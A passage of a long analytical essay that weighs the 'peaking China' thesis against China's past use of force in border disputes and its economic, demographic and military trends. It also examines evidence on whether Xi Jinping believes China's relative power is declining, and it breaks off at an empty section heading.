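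Between 1960 and 1963, with the economy in ruins and tens of millions dead of hunger, China settled borders with six neighbours. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, Deng told officials to stay calm, and over the next few years China normalised relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. When the Shanghai stock index lost almost 45% between June 2015 and February 2016, the government intervened in the markets and started no violent crisis abroad.

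Fravel thinks the Communist Party needs a distraction less than most governments do, because it controls the news and can stop protests quickly. In November 2022 the police used phone location data to find people protesting against the "zero COVID" policy, and the demonstrations ended within days. China also has no good target. Beating the Philippines would impress nobody in China, and a failed attack on Taiwan would be the worst outcome a Chinese leader could face.

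Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*, by contrast, argues that Xi can use foreign crises to protect himself against discontented members of the elite, who would hesitate to topple a popular leader. Fravel's point about protests doesn't rule this out, since the threat comes from inside the party. But it still depends on the public rallying behind Xi in a foreign quarrel. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, a survey experiment in China, found no evidence that discontent over the coronavirus or an economic slowdown increases support for an aggressive foreign policy.

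The better reason for doubting that this record applies to Taiwan is that nearly all the concessions concerned remote borderlands, where Fravel argues Beijing cared more about keeping control of its own side than about gaining land. He classes Taiwan separately as a "homeland" dispute, along with Hong Kong and Macao, both of which China recovered by agreement. China's willingness to give up a mountain pass to secure Tibet does not show that it would give up its claim to Taiwan to secure its hold on Beijing.

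Even the years after the Great Leap were not uniformly peaceful. Zelikow describes China as becoming more aggressive, openly breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India in 1962. Fravel counts the same years as conciliatory because of the border settlements. Both descriptions are accurate, which leaves the question of why China went to war with India but signed treaties with six other neighbours.

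### Force when a claim is weakening

Fravel argues that India was gaining ground. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) defines a state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute by how much of the disputed land it holds and how much military force it can project over the whole area. A state whose rival is gaining bargaining power expects to be in a weaker position if it waits, so it becomes more willing to use force. This is the preventive motive applied to a particular piece of land.

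China used force in six of the twenty-three disputes, sixteen times in all. On land it fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which were strong enough to change the local balance, but not its weaker neighbours. Elsewhere it mostly used force where it held little or none of the territory. The fighting gained it less than 3% of the land it contested.

Before China attacked India, New Delhi had been moving troops forward along the disputed border while China was suffering a famine and facing unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang. Chinese leaders thought India was taking advantage of these problems. Mao reportedly believed that an attack would bring ten years of stability on the border, and China withdrew soon after winning. China's domestic weakness contributed to the war by making the Indian advance look more threatening.

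China began shelling the island of Jinmen in September 1954, while Washington and Taipei were discussing a defence treaty. Mao had told the Politburo in July that China must find ways to stop the treaty and that doing nothing would be a serious political mistake. Washington and Taipei signed it in December anyway.

China shelled Jinmen again in 1958, after learning that the United States planned to base nuclear-tipped missiles on Taiwan. Fravel accepts that Mao timed the shelling partly to rally support for the Great Leap. But Mao was trying to mobilise the country for rapid economic growth rather than distract it from a downturn. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (2023) notes that he also wanted to avoid outright war.

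China's missile tests of 1995 and 1996 are the hardest case for the peaking-China thesis to explain. China's economy was growing fast and its overall power was rising. But democracy in Taiwan had increased support for formal independence, and Beijing thought Washington was encouraging it. China used force because its position on Taiwan was getting worse.

This case also helps to choose between Fravel's account and that of Thomas Christensen of Columbia University, who influenced him. Christensen's *Windows and War* examines how trends in China's position affect its use of force. Fravel says his version of the preventive logic concerns bargaining power in a dispute, not China's overall position in the international system.

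Brands and Beckley's thesis depends on the broader version, which some of the historical record supports. *What Will Drive China to War?* cites Christensen among the scholars who find that China attacks when it worries that its enemies are closing in. In the summer of 1950, before China entered the Korean War, Mao warned the Politburo that victory in Korea might make the Americans "dizzy with success", according to the Atlantic Council. But the People's Republic was then less than a year old and had hardly begun to rise. Its leaders feared an approaching enemy, and a state can have that fear at any stage of its growth.

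Fravel's theory has exceptions too. He admits that it does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, which were part of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. The theory also fits poorly with the years after Tiananmen. Vietnam occupied five more features in the disputed Spratly Islands between 1989 and 1991, when the Chinese regime was insecure and had recently shown that it could seize reefs there by force. Fravel's logic implies a high risk that China would use force in these conditions, but it normalised relations with Vietnam and did not take another reef until 1994, when it took one claimed by the Philippines.

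### The Soviet border in 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. China was much weaker than the Soviet Union and still recovering from the worst of the Cultural Revolution, so the attack looks like a reckless gamble, contrary to the view that declining states retrench.

Border talks between China and the Soviet Union stalled in 1964. Over the next few years the Soviet Union doubled its infantry divisions in the Russian Far East and Mongolia, and from 1967 its troops patrolled the border more assertively. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, concludes that Mao wanted to teach Moscow a "bitter lesson" and deter an attack by showing that China would fight.

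Some historians prefer a domestic explanation. Danhui Li, who studies the Communist Party's history, thinks Mao wanted to unite the party before its congress that April. Fravel replies that a leader looking for a distraction would have acted in 1967, when the disorder was worst. That is not conclusive, since Mao might have wanted unity most when he was trying to end the disorder. But unlike the congress, the Soviet build-up explains why he chose that enemy.

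Soviet leaders did not take the intended lesson from the ambush. They saw it as aggression, and on 15 March the two sides fought a larger battle that Moscow probably started. Moscow then offered talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Beijing ignored both until 27 August, when the head of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials also thought the Soviet Union might attack Chinese nuclear sites.

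A few weeks later China agreed to negotiate. Its leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing in October and put the country's small nuclear force on full alert, the only time they have done so. Soviet troop numbers kept rising in the 1970s, but the border calmed because China moved reserves north and Soviet patrols became less aggressive. China also sought better relations with the United States, which Zelikow treats as a clear case of retrenchment.

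In less than three years, Mao responded to the Soviet threat with an ambush, negotiations and a new partnership, though China was weak throughout. He became more cautious once he believed another clash could bring a nuclear attack, and once diplomacy offered another way to hold off the Soviet Union.

### What separates caution from aggression

A state that retrenches gives up things it values less to protect what it values most. Russia could abandon Manchuria after 1905 and still be a great power in Europe. A declining China might lend less abroad or settle its border dispute with India for the same reason. But it would be cutting back partly to save resources for Taiwan, so the high rate of retrenchment among declining powers is only weak evidence against an invasion.

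A slump seems most dangerous when a rival appears to be exploiting it. The stock market crash of 2015 passed without a foreign crisis. In September 2012, by contrast, Japan's government bought three of the disputed Senkaku Islands just as the Communist Party was preparing to change its leaders. Beijing suspected that Tokyo was taking advantage of the transition and sent regular patrols into the waters around the islands. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, argues that China responded this way because Japan had challenged its already weak claim. The dispute, which China had kept quiet before 2010, appeared to stabilise again from late 2013.

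Leaders also need the means to act. In 1959 South Vietnam drove Chinese fishermen off several of the Paracel Islands, and China, which had almost no navy, did nothing. When the two countries clashed again in 1974, China took all of the islands. Against Taiwan it has so far used shelling and missile tests, which is what Fravel expects of a state that cannot reach all the land it claims. A China that could land an army on Taiwan would have an option Mao never had, so its past restraint is a poor guide to how far it would go.

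Finally, states find it easier to be cautious when waiting does not seem to mean losing. Fravel thinks Washington helped avert crises over Taiwan in 1999 and 2002 by signalling that it did not support attempts by Taiwan's presidents to change the island's status. *China's Closing Window* (2025), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, similarly argues that pressure could drive Beijing to escalate recklessly, but that deterrence combined with ways to back down could restrain it. Beckley's 2023 article is more careful on this point than *Danger Zone*, as Drezner noticed. It warns against upgrading Taiwan's diplomatic status, because that would provoke Beijing without making the island easier to defend.

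## Whether China's relative power is peaking

China meets Beckley's test for a peaking power, since its annual growth fell from about 10% in 2009–2012 to around 5% in 2024, by Hass's figures. It is harder to say whether China is also declining relative to its rivals, because the figures conflict. Since 2021 its economy has shrunk relative to America's in dollars but grown relative to it in actual output. China's population is falling, but its navy is still growing.

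### Two ways of counting the economy

At market exchange rates, China's economy came closest in size to America's in 2021. *Beijing's Big Problem*, a Wall Street Journal report (Emont, 2026), puts its size that year at around three quarters of the American economy and 18.5% of the world's. By the end of 2025 it was less than two thirds the size of America's and made up about 16.5% of the world's. This is probably the best single statistic for the peaking-China thesis, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

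Weak prices and a weak currency, rather than lower output, have reduced China's GDP relative to that of the United States. The investment firm DoubleLine, which dates the peak to 2022, calculates that real growth since then would by itself have raised the ratio of Chinese to US GDP by about 5.5 percentage points. Instead, the ratio fell from nearly 74% to roughly 63%.

Exchange rates have since started to raise China's output relative to America's. The International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put Chinese output this year at $21.55 trillion and American output at $32.64 trillion, a ratio of 66%. The yuan had gained more than 4% against the dollar by October, according to The Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026), which probably explains much of the rebound. Neither this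 currency movement nor the earlier fall changed the number of ships in the Chinese navy.

Purchasing-power figures avoid the problem by valuing the same goods at the same price in both countries. On this measure, China's economy is a third larger than America's and growing twice as fast, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank. It estimates that China added just under $1 trillion of output in the first half of 2026, while the United States was on course to add a little over $300 billion.

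The right measure depends on what China is buying. China pays its soldiers and shipyards in yuan, but it needs foreign currency for oil and imported machinery. Purchasing power is the better guide for a war fought close to the Chinese coast with mostly Chinese-made weapons. It still overstates China's strength somewhat, because low prices for rent and haircuts raise the total but don't make jet engines cheaper.

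### How fast China is still gaining

China's official growth rate was 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). The IMF expects 4.5% for the whole year and 4.0% in 2027, against 2.3% for the United States in both years, as dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026) reports. In real terms, China is still catching up, but more slowly. If it kept growing 1.7 points a year faster, at constant prices and exchange rates, its economy would take about 25 years to match that of the United States at market rates, and the lead is unlikely to last that long.

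All this assumes the official numbers are roughly right. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) gives a good reason to doubt them. Spending on fixed assets such as factories, roads and housing fell by 8% in the third quarter of 2025, yet the national accounts reportedly showed investment adding 0.9 points to growth. Rhodium, a research firm that has long questioned Chinese statistics, says this "makes no sense". Fixed investment fell by another 7.2% in the first nine months of 2026, and property investment by 20.6%, but headline growth slowed only slightly. If true growth were two points below the official rate, China would hardly be gaining on the United States.

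Debt also weighs on China's economy. Hass puts total debt at 288% of GDP in 2023, and Beckley told Tufts Now that it was above 300% and rising quickly. Local governments alone have 70 trillion yuan of hidden debt, more than twice Germany's GDP. They used to raise nearly a third of the revenue they needed by selling land to developers, but the property slump has wrecked that income.

China's stagnant home economy is bad for households, but it may be less bad for the armed forces. In China Leadership Monitor, Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that booming exports and a stagnant home economy are part of a deliberate strategy. Beijing holds down savers' returns and puts the money into advanced manufacturing and technological self-sufficiency to win its competition with the United States. The strategy also leads to thin profits, stagnant wages and foreign resistance to Chinese exports, which may eventually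 undermine it. Until then, GDP growth will tend to understate how quickly China is gaining the industrial capacity that matters in a war.

China is weak in finance. Ruchir Sharma points out that the yuan makes up 2% of central banks' reserves, though China produces 17% of world output (summarised in Fortune, 2026). That leaves Beijing exposed to financial sanctions, but nothing suggests that its exposure would grow if it waited a few years.

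### A shrinking population

The population figures are worse than most forecasters expected. China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, less than half the number a decade earlier and the fewest since 1939, when the country had 400 to 500 million people. With 11.3 million deaths, the population fell by 3.4 million. Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now* estimates that China will lose nearly 60 million people over the next decade. The fertility rate is about 1.0 births per woman, half the rate needed to keep a population stable, as Ross Douthat noted in a May 2026 New York Times column reprinted by DT Next.

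A recovery in births looks unlikely. Births halved over a decade in which the number of women of childbearing age fell by only 13%, so most of the drop comes from people marrying later or not at all, and having fewer children. Beijing now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, but Singapore has offered such incentives for much longer, and its fertility rate still fell to 0.87 in 2025.

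China's age structure matters more than its total population. According to an essay on China's "long twilight" in Foreign Affairs this year, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval carried in Russian, the working-age share of the population rose from 57% in 1978 to almost 75% in 2010 and has fallen since. People aged 65 and over now make up about 15% of the population, a share that will reach about 30% in the 2040s. The American share is already higher, at 19%, but will rise much more slowly, to just over 23% in 2060. Most of China's disadvantage from aging is therefore still to come.

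The essay's larger complaint is that China's leaders could soften the effects of ageing but are too afraid of upsetting the groups that benefit from the present system. Chinese researchers expect the main urban pension fund to run out of money by the mid-2030s, yet the rise in the retirement age that Beijing announced in 2024 will not take full effect until 2040. Carl Minzner, a law professor at Fordham University, makes much the same argument in an interview reported in Adevărul's Romanian-language article *China, în fața unei crize fără precedent*. The article also cites an IMF estimate that ageing could take about two percentage points a year off Chinese growth between 2024 and 2050. That roughly equals China's current growth lead over the United States, though the 2026 figures already reflect some of the effect.

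Eberstadt, in *China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power*, thinks demography may have helped deny Beijing its chance of becoming the world's leading power. That could well be right about the middle of the century, but demography has much less bearing on a war in the next ten years. Fewer births in 2025 will mean fewer recruits in 2043, but the soldiers who would fight in 2030 were born before births collapsed. RAND researchers cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can China Stop Its Demographic Slide?* expect a more technical Chinese military to need fewer but better recruits. The difficulty will be competing with other employers for the most able.

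Ageing will affect the armed forces through the budget well before the army runs short of 18-year-olds, because pensions will compete with weapons for money. In 2025 the government spent 2.9 trillion yuan, a tenth of its general budget, to cover the deficit in social security. Rhodium calculates that China had 4.4 workers for each elderly person in 2024 and will have 2.8 in 2035. But this pressure builds over a decade or more and does not set a particular year by which Beijing must act.

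### Whether the encirclement is holding

Hass rejects the thesis but accepts that other countries are combining against China. He points to the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and to AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Asian countries are also spending more on defence and training their forces to work together.

American policy since 2025 has loosened some of these ties. Douthat thinks Washington's "obnoxious and bullying" leadership has given China a reputation for relative stability. But Yun Sun, another contributor to China Leadership Monitor, finds that America's allies have come to doubt Washington without moving closer to Beijing. If Japan trusts America less, it may well arm itself faster, which would not make an invasion of Taiwan easier.

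China had already been trying to reduce its encirclement. By 2024, according to Hass, it had lowered tensions with Vietnam, sought better relations with Australia and New Zealand, and stabilised relations with Japan and South Korea. Encirclement is easier to reverse than population ageing because a coalition that forms in response to Chinese behaviour can weaken when that behaviour changes.

Trade barriers have so far done little to shut China out. It ran a record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, despite the Trump administration's trade war, and its total trade grew by 18.8% in the first nine months of 2026. *China's Moment of Weakness*, a Foreign Affairs article that Rhodium summarises on its website, interprets this success as a sign of weakness. It argues that Chinese consumers and companies buy too little, so factories sell the excess goods abroad at lower prices, and the country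 now depends entirely on exports for growth.

If that is right, Beijing has a strong reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, which would close many of the markets that keep its economy growing. According to the article, the effort to keep those markets open explains much of China's recent diplomacy towards both Trump and Europe. But the restraint lasts only while the markets are open. In Beckley's account of the 1930s, a slowing power becomes most dangerous when foreigners stop buying its goods, and that loss would hurt a country dependent on exports more than most.

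The weakening of American alliances could encourage Beijing either to wait or to act soon. If Chinese leaders expect the alliances to keep weakening, they have reason to wait. If they expect the next American president to repair them, they have reason to act before that happens. Neither incentive comes from China's own economic slowdown.

### Factories, ships and missiles

Manufacturing is growing as a share of China's economy, at a stage of development when it usually shrinks. It reached 25.7% of GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up 0.6 percentage points from the year before, according to *China's new growth drivers gain ground* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Official figures show that high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3%, industrial robot output by 29.1% and lithium battery output by 39.5%. These numbers come from the statistics bureau that Rhodium distrusts,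 but export figures are harder to fake because foreign customs offices also count the goods.

Shipbuilding is the clearest example of this advantage. Chinese yards built more than 26 million tons of merchant ships in 2023, which Hass says is 40% more than the United States managed at its peak in the Second World War. Although these were not warships, yards, steel and welders would matter a great deal in a long war, in which each side had to replace its losses. China's navy is also the world's largest by number of surface ships, though by that measure a small corvette counts the same as an aircraft carrier.

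Douthat adds drones, robots and machine tools to the list of things China builds far faster than the United States. China also spends heavily on research, roughly $515 billion in 2019 compared with $633 billion in the United States. In 2026, China's investment in intellectual property rose by 9.3% while its total fixed investment fell.

China has spent much of its military budget on keeping American forces away from its coast. Agee's *Peak China?*, a chapter that broadly supports the thesis, describes layers of long-range missiles, air defences, electronic warfare and submarines that would make it very dangerous for the United States to intervene. In their war games, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) consistently find that China could inflict serious losses in a short war near its shores.

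Agee also describes weaknesses that this build-up has not fixed. An invasion would require a huge amphibious landing under fire, which analysts compare to Normandy. Xi's purges have removed many senior officers, promotion depends on loyalty as well as ability, and tight party control leaves little room for initiative in battle. China also has few trusted allies to help it. Time and training could reduce most of these weaknesses, which gives Beijing a reason to wait.

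Beckley would answer that scale isn't the same as power. In the Tufts interview he called the Chinese economy brittle because it depends heavily on imports and foreign markets. He doubts that China could turn its size into usable strength in a major crisis. This view is in tension with the thesis, because the weaker China would be in a long war, the less it has to gain from starting one, unless its leaders expect to win quickly.

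### American missiles and the war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran left a gap in American defences that is unrelated to Chinese growth. The fighting used up large numbers of long-range missiles and of the interceptors that Patriot and THAAD systems fire at incoming missiles. Russell Howard, a retired American general, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Is China a Peaked Power?* (2026) that restoring the stocks to their pre-war level would take years, citing a May 2026 CSIS study by Mark Cancian and Chris Park.

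These are the weapons the United States would need most in a war over Taiwan. Its bases in Japan and Guam are within range of Chinese missiles, and its commanders would want ships and aircraft to fire from as far away as possible. Douthat had believed six months earlier that experience in Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela gave America an advantage. He changed his mind after watching it deplete its weapons stocks against a regional power and fight only to a stalemate.

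Howard presents the shortage as an opening for a power that has peaked and believes its time to act is running out. The advantage will shrink as American factories replenish stocks. But a China that was still rising fast would notice the same shortage and might be just as tempted to attack. An attack during these years would therefore not by itself show that Beijing had acted out of fear of decline.

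China's temptation to exploit the missile shortfall depends on how many of the missing missiles would have changed the outcome of a war, which outsiders can't easily judge. China had not tried to exploit the shortfall by early December 2026, but that is only weak evidence of restraint, since a landing on Taiwan would take months to prepare and China's army may not think it is ready.

### The case that China has not peaked

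The fullest answer to Brands and Beckley on this premise is *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (2022), published in Foreign Affairs in the same month as *Danger Zone*. In it, Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist in the Chinese military at Stanford, and the economist Derek Scissors accept that China's economy will eventually decline but deny that it will fall hard or soon. They consider China's debt a chronic problem rather than an acute one. By their measure, it was 263% of GDP at the end of 2019, only slightly above the American figure of 255%. The workforce had probably been shrinking for a decade, but nobody thinks Chinese power peaked in 2012, and the economy had kept growing faster than America's.

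Their military argument is stronger still. China built its forces while spending about a third as much as the United States, and by their figures it never devoted more than 1.9% of its GDP to defence. The United States spent 3.7% in 2020. China could therefore nearly double its military budget without any economic growth by spending the same share of GDP as the United States. Official Chinese budgets omit some spending, as Agee notes, so the true room for increase is smaller. Mastro and Scissors expected China to have 450 to 500 ships in about ten years, a fleet size the United States was not due to reach until 2045.

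Four years on, their forecast has held up fairly well. China's economy has slipped further in dollar terms, and births have dropped faster, than they foresaw. But they thought China could not become a leading innovator under its present system, which looks too pessimistic given its lead in batteries and electric vehicles. *China's Moment of Weakness* disputes their military forecast and predicts that Beijing will struggle to keep modernising its forces as its fiscal resources shrink, though it concedes that a government can always prioritise military spending.

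Mastro and Scissors think a confident China and an anxious one would both be aggressive over Taiwan, and that Xi may use force once he trusts his army to win. But the war might end differently, because a China that believes it has only one chance may fight to the finish, while one that expects other chances can seize an offshore island, declare that it has taught the separatists a lesson, and stop. They want Washington to prepare equally for a war in 2027 and one in 2037.

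Evan Medeiros, who advised President Obama on Asia, attacked the idea in a 2024 essay, "The Delusion of Peak China". He relies largely on how Xi sees China's prospects, which bears more on the thesis's third premise than on the figures. The Wire China's *Peak Confusion*, from the same year, warns that misjudging China's economic health and military potential could cause serious mistakes in American policy.

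Hass objects that the theory treats China as an inanimate object blown off course by historic forces, when its leaders can see the same problems and respond to them. Their export drive and their diplomacy with neighbours are such responses. He also worries that the theory distorts American judgement, because analysts who expect Chinese aggression will read every Chinese action as a step towards it. Some have treated Beijing's stockpiling of food and energy as preparation for war, though it has stockpiled openly for many years and for wider reasons.

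The second objection is about the dangers of believing the thesis, but the thesis could still be true. The first objection is stronger because trends in debt and births limit what Beijing can do but leave it a good deal of choice about which kinds of power to protect.

Beckley's newer view that no great power is rising fast weakens this premise. He defines a rising power as one whose economy and military are advancing much faster than the global average, and says such rises have become very hard because populations are ageing and many powers are already rich. China's expected growth of 4.5% in 2026, not far above the world's 3.1%, fits his view. India, at 7.0%, looks like an exception, though Beckley doubts that it has the skills or the state capacity to turn its young population into a source of strength.

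If every major power is slowing, however, China's slowdown does not show that it is falling behind. Beckley believes that China's long-term position is much worse than that of most major powers, and the population figures support him, but he admits that the United States has heavy debt, weak productivity growth and polarised politics. General stagnation could leave the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged. Beckley also raises the more hopeful possibility that older and more indebted societies are less willing to support military adventures.

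### Why the peaks come at different times

The measures do not turn together.

| Measure | High point | Latest position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age share of population | 2010 | Falling from almost 75% | Minval |
| Total population | 2021 | Falling by 3 to 4 million a year | Minval |
| Share of world output, market rates | 2021 | About 16.5% in 2025, down from 18.5% | Emont |
| Output relative to America's, market rates | 2021 or 2022 | Fell to about 63%; 66% forecast for 2026 | DoubleLine, Voronoi |
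| Output relative to America's, purchasing power | Not yet | A third larger and growing faster | CEPR |
| Military strength in Asia | Not yet | Expected in 2022 to be greater by 2035 | Mastro and Scissors |

Military power usually peaks later than economic power because a navy is built up over many years of spending. A hypothetical country might launch 20 warships a year and retire eight. If a slump cut its shipbuilding by a quarter, it would still launch 15 a year, and its fleet would grow by seven. The fleet would start to shrink only if launches fell below eight a year, or decades later, when the ships built during the boom wore out together.

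This delay could make the danger last longer than the decade Brands and Beckley predict. If China's economic position was strongest in 2021 and its military position will be strongest after 2035, its leaders face more than a decade in which they can see decline coming while their ability to fight improves.

But the same delay is also a reason to wait. In the earlier example, China had a 50% chance of winning now and a 40% chance later. Suppose its chance is instead 50% today, 55% in 2033 and 40% in 2045. A leader who cares only about winning should then wait until 2033 rather than attack in 2027, despite the expected decline by 2045. On this view, the preventive motive would be strongest in the 2030s, close to the military peak.

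Whether China's relative power is peaking depends on American rearmament as much as on China. Brands and Beckley's forecast of a peak in the late 2020s assumes that new American and Taiwanese weapons will arrive then, but Mastro and Scissors expected American rearmament to be too slow to reverse the trend for at least a decade. American shipbuilding and missile production over the next few years will do more to settle the question than Chinese GDP figures. Xi's age is a further complication, because he will be 82 in 2035 and the best moment for China may come too late for him.

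In 2020 Douthat predicted a "Chinese decade" of maximum danger, followed by a better balance for the United States. He now thinks Chinese overconfidence might keep the peace, because Beijing would keep putting off a test of strength until its best chance had passed. But if Xi and his circle see the economic and demographic trends clearly, he expects them to have a plan for confrontation "very, very soon". That inference overlooks a delay, since an ageing population and a smaller share of world output will weaken China's forces mostly in the 2040s and after. Of the conditions Douthat describes, the shortage of American missiles is the most likely to change within a few years.

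## What Chinese leaders believe about their country's future

The thesis's third premise is that China's leaders expect their position to get worse and act on that expectation. Growth figures and birth rates cannot establish this, because leaders can misjudge their country's prospects. If China were peaking but its leaders expected it to keep rising, they would have no reason to hurry into a war that they thought would be easier to win later. But they might attack while China was still gaining on its rivals if they wrongly believed it was declining.

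Hass thinks the thesis is wrong about what China's leaders believe. In 2024 he found no public evidence that they think China's power is peaking or feel any urgency to act before it declines. The defence website War on the Rocks discussed the question in a podcast this June. In *Is Time on China's Side?*, Cheng, Rapp-Hooper and colleagues (2026) consider how Chinese leaders may be thinking about time and Taiwan, but say only that countries which think their position is improving "often" choose patience. China's missile tests of 1995 and 1996 are a counterexample.

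### Signs of confidence

In January 2021, five days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Xi told officials that "time and momentum are on our side" (*On the New Development Stage, Philosophy and Dynamic*, English text, Xi 2025). He was comparing how different countries had handled the pandemic. He also said China would achieve "basic socialist modernization" by 2035 and become a great modern country by the middle of the century.

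In the same speech, Xi recalled announcing in 2013 that China's economy had entered a "new normal", and said the party had stopped treating GDP growth as the only measure of success. He has known for more than a decade that the boom is over. But he does not say that China is losing ground to its rivals, which a leader must believe to have a preventive motive.

Chinese officials often express their optimism by saying that "the East is rising and the West is declining". Global Voices (2025) credits Xi with introducing the phrase in 2020, though Shi, writing in the South China Morning Post, traces it to 2014. Xi used it in a February 2023 speech to new members of the party's Central Committee, which appeared in English as *Comprehensively Advancing the Building of a Strong Country* (2024).

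In *Occidental Fall*, a February 2026 study of Chinese views of American decline, Czin and Matthias point out that Xi said this at an odd time. He had just abandoned his "zero COVID" policy. The American economy was growing strongly, Washington had cut off China's supply of advanced chips four months earlier, and ChatGPT had recently come out. Either Xi's confidence does not depend much on current events, or he was saying what a party leader is expected to say.

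Czin and Matthias found that Chinese academic journals used the phrase much less after 2021, while newspapers took it up again after Donald Trump's return to office. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a study by two Brookings researchers found that the use of terms for American decline nearly doubled in official Chinese sources in 2025.

Xi also answered the thesis directly in March 2024, when he told visiting American executives that China had not collapsed as "China Collapse Theory" predicted, and would not peak because of "China Peak Theory".

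The party's plan for 2026 to 2030 is confident too. In Xinhua's *Xi urges seizing window of opportunity* (2025), Xi calls these five years a "window of opportunity" to gain the strategic initiative. He was talking about modernising the economy in the face of foreign competition, not the kind of window Brands and Beckley warn about. Czin and Matthias note that the previous plan's documents did not mention taking the initiative. Weeks before the party approved the new proposals, China had imposed sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in products from phones to fighter jets. Czin and Matthias see this as Xi moving from defence to offence. A confident China may therefore be harder to deal with than a worried one, but it has less reason to risk everything on a war this decade.

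### Signs of worry

Chinese leaders also often talk about danger. In March 2023 Xi complained that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement, and suppression" of China. Chatham House (2025) counted keywords in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, and found that perceptions of American hostility have risen significantly since 2018.

Xi has trained officials to expect trouble. In 2018 he listed 16 risks in eight fields, and in 2019 he convened a study session on worst-case thinking, warning of "black swans" (shocks nobody foresees) and "grey rhinos" (obvious dangers that people ignore). *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) quotes his more recent warning that the country may face "rough seas or even raging storms". In 2021 Xi said that opportunities generally outweighed challenges, but the proposals for the new plan, as translated by CSET,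 a research centre at Georgetown University, say only that opportunities coincide with risks and challenges. Xi still judged the long-term trends sound in his explanation of the proposals (English version, Fujian Provincial Government, 2025).

Nearly all of this is worry about what hostile foreigners might do. A rising power has as much reason as a declining one to fear that the leading state will try to hold it back, so the language of containment is weak evidence that Xi thinks China has peaked.

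China's push for self-reliance looks more like preparation for a long contest than for a war soon. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) says in its annual threat assessment that Beijing is trying to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, and that it reduces tension with Washington partly to "buy time to strengthen its position". Self-reliance would help China withstand wartime sanctions, so the push is also consistent with planning for a war. But a new chip industry takes many years to build. As long as the programme is making progress, China will be less exposed to sanctions in 2032 than in 2027, which gives it a reason to wait.

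Czin and Matthias found that Chinese analysts apply something much like the peaking-China thesis to the United States. In their view, America is declining but still strong, and may lash out as its position worsens. Lenin taught that capitalist powers become more violent as they lose their dominance, so the party can count American pressure as further proof of American decline. Its leaders have mostly concluded from this that they should avoid provoking Washington while the decline continues. Foreign ministry officials say that China "will not gamble on the United States losing".

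This patience depends on American decline being permanent. *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power*, Cho and Le Corre's Asia Society forecast for 2026, describes a less likely course in which Chinese leaders decide that the United States is too divided and overstretched to respond, and put sustained military pressure on Taiwan before the United States recovers. Leaders who thought this way would believe they had limited time to act, even if they had no fear for China's own future. In an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), the Chinese analyst Jia Min says that "the East is rising" described a particular moment and was never a permanent verdict on the West. That is a sensible view, and if Xi shares it, he has somewhat less reason to be patient.

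### Public words and private beliefs

Hass's failure to find public pessimism is weaker evidence of private confidence than it might seem, because a Communist leader could hardly tell new Central Committee members that the country's best days were over. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Xi would sound confident 95% of the time if he were confident and 85% of the time if he were privately worried. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after hearing a confident speech, put the chance that he means it at only about 53%.

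The party also controls which speeches the public sees. Jeong writes in *Xi Jinping, Ahead of Lunar New Year* that state media first summarise the leaders' confidential speeches, and the party later releases some of the full texts. The February 2023 speech appeared in Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, almost two years after Xi gave it and less than three weeks before Trump's second inauguration.

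Cho and Le Corre are unsure whether Xi privately believes that America is in lasting decline or only finds the idea useful at home. Czin and Matthias think he probably does both.

Leaks are better evidence than public statements, but they are rare. Rudd (2022), in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, draws on a 2013 speech to party leaders that became public only through a leak. In it, Xi dwelt on the ideological decay that had brought down Soviet communism and on Western efforts to divide China. The speech shows fear for the party's survival, but Xi could have that fear and still expect the country to grow steadily stronger.

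Officials, former officials and think-tank experts who spoke privately with Hass in Beijing in May 2024 mostly took the official line that the East was gaining on the West. They are used to talking to Americans, so they may not have been fully candid. The researcher Yu Jie, whom Hass cites, sorts Chinese experts into three camps according to how far they think America has declined. Even her "pessimists", who include well-known scholars such as Wang Jisi and Yan Xuetong, are warning Beijing not to underestimate American resilience, which is a much weaker claim than that China has peaked. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China Rises in an Unstable World* (2026) surveyed Chinese scholars' forecasts and found that they expect China's influence to keep growing.

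A state that censors economists would produce much the same pattern whatever they thought. But Beijing has tolerated warnings about American strength. As recently as September, Yu Tiejun of Peking University told a conference in Singapore that the United States should be "more confident" about competing in technology (Ang 2026, *U.S.-China rivalry risks 'over-securitization of almost everything'*). Xi probably believes that China is still gaining. The evidence for this is only moderately good, but there is hardly any for the opposite view.

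### What Xi hears

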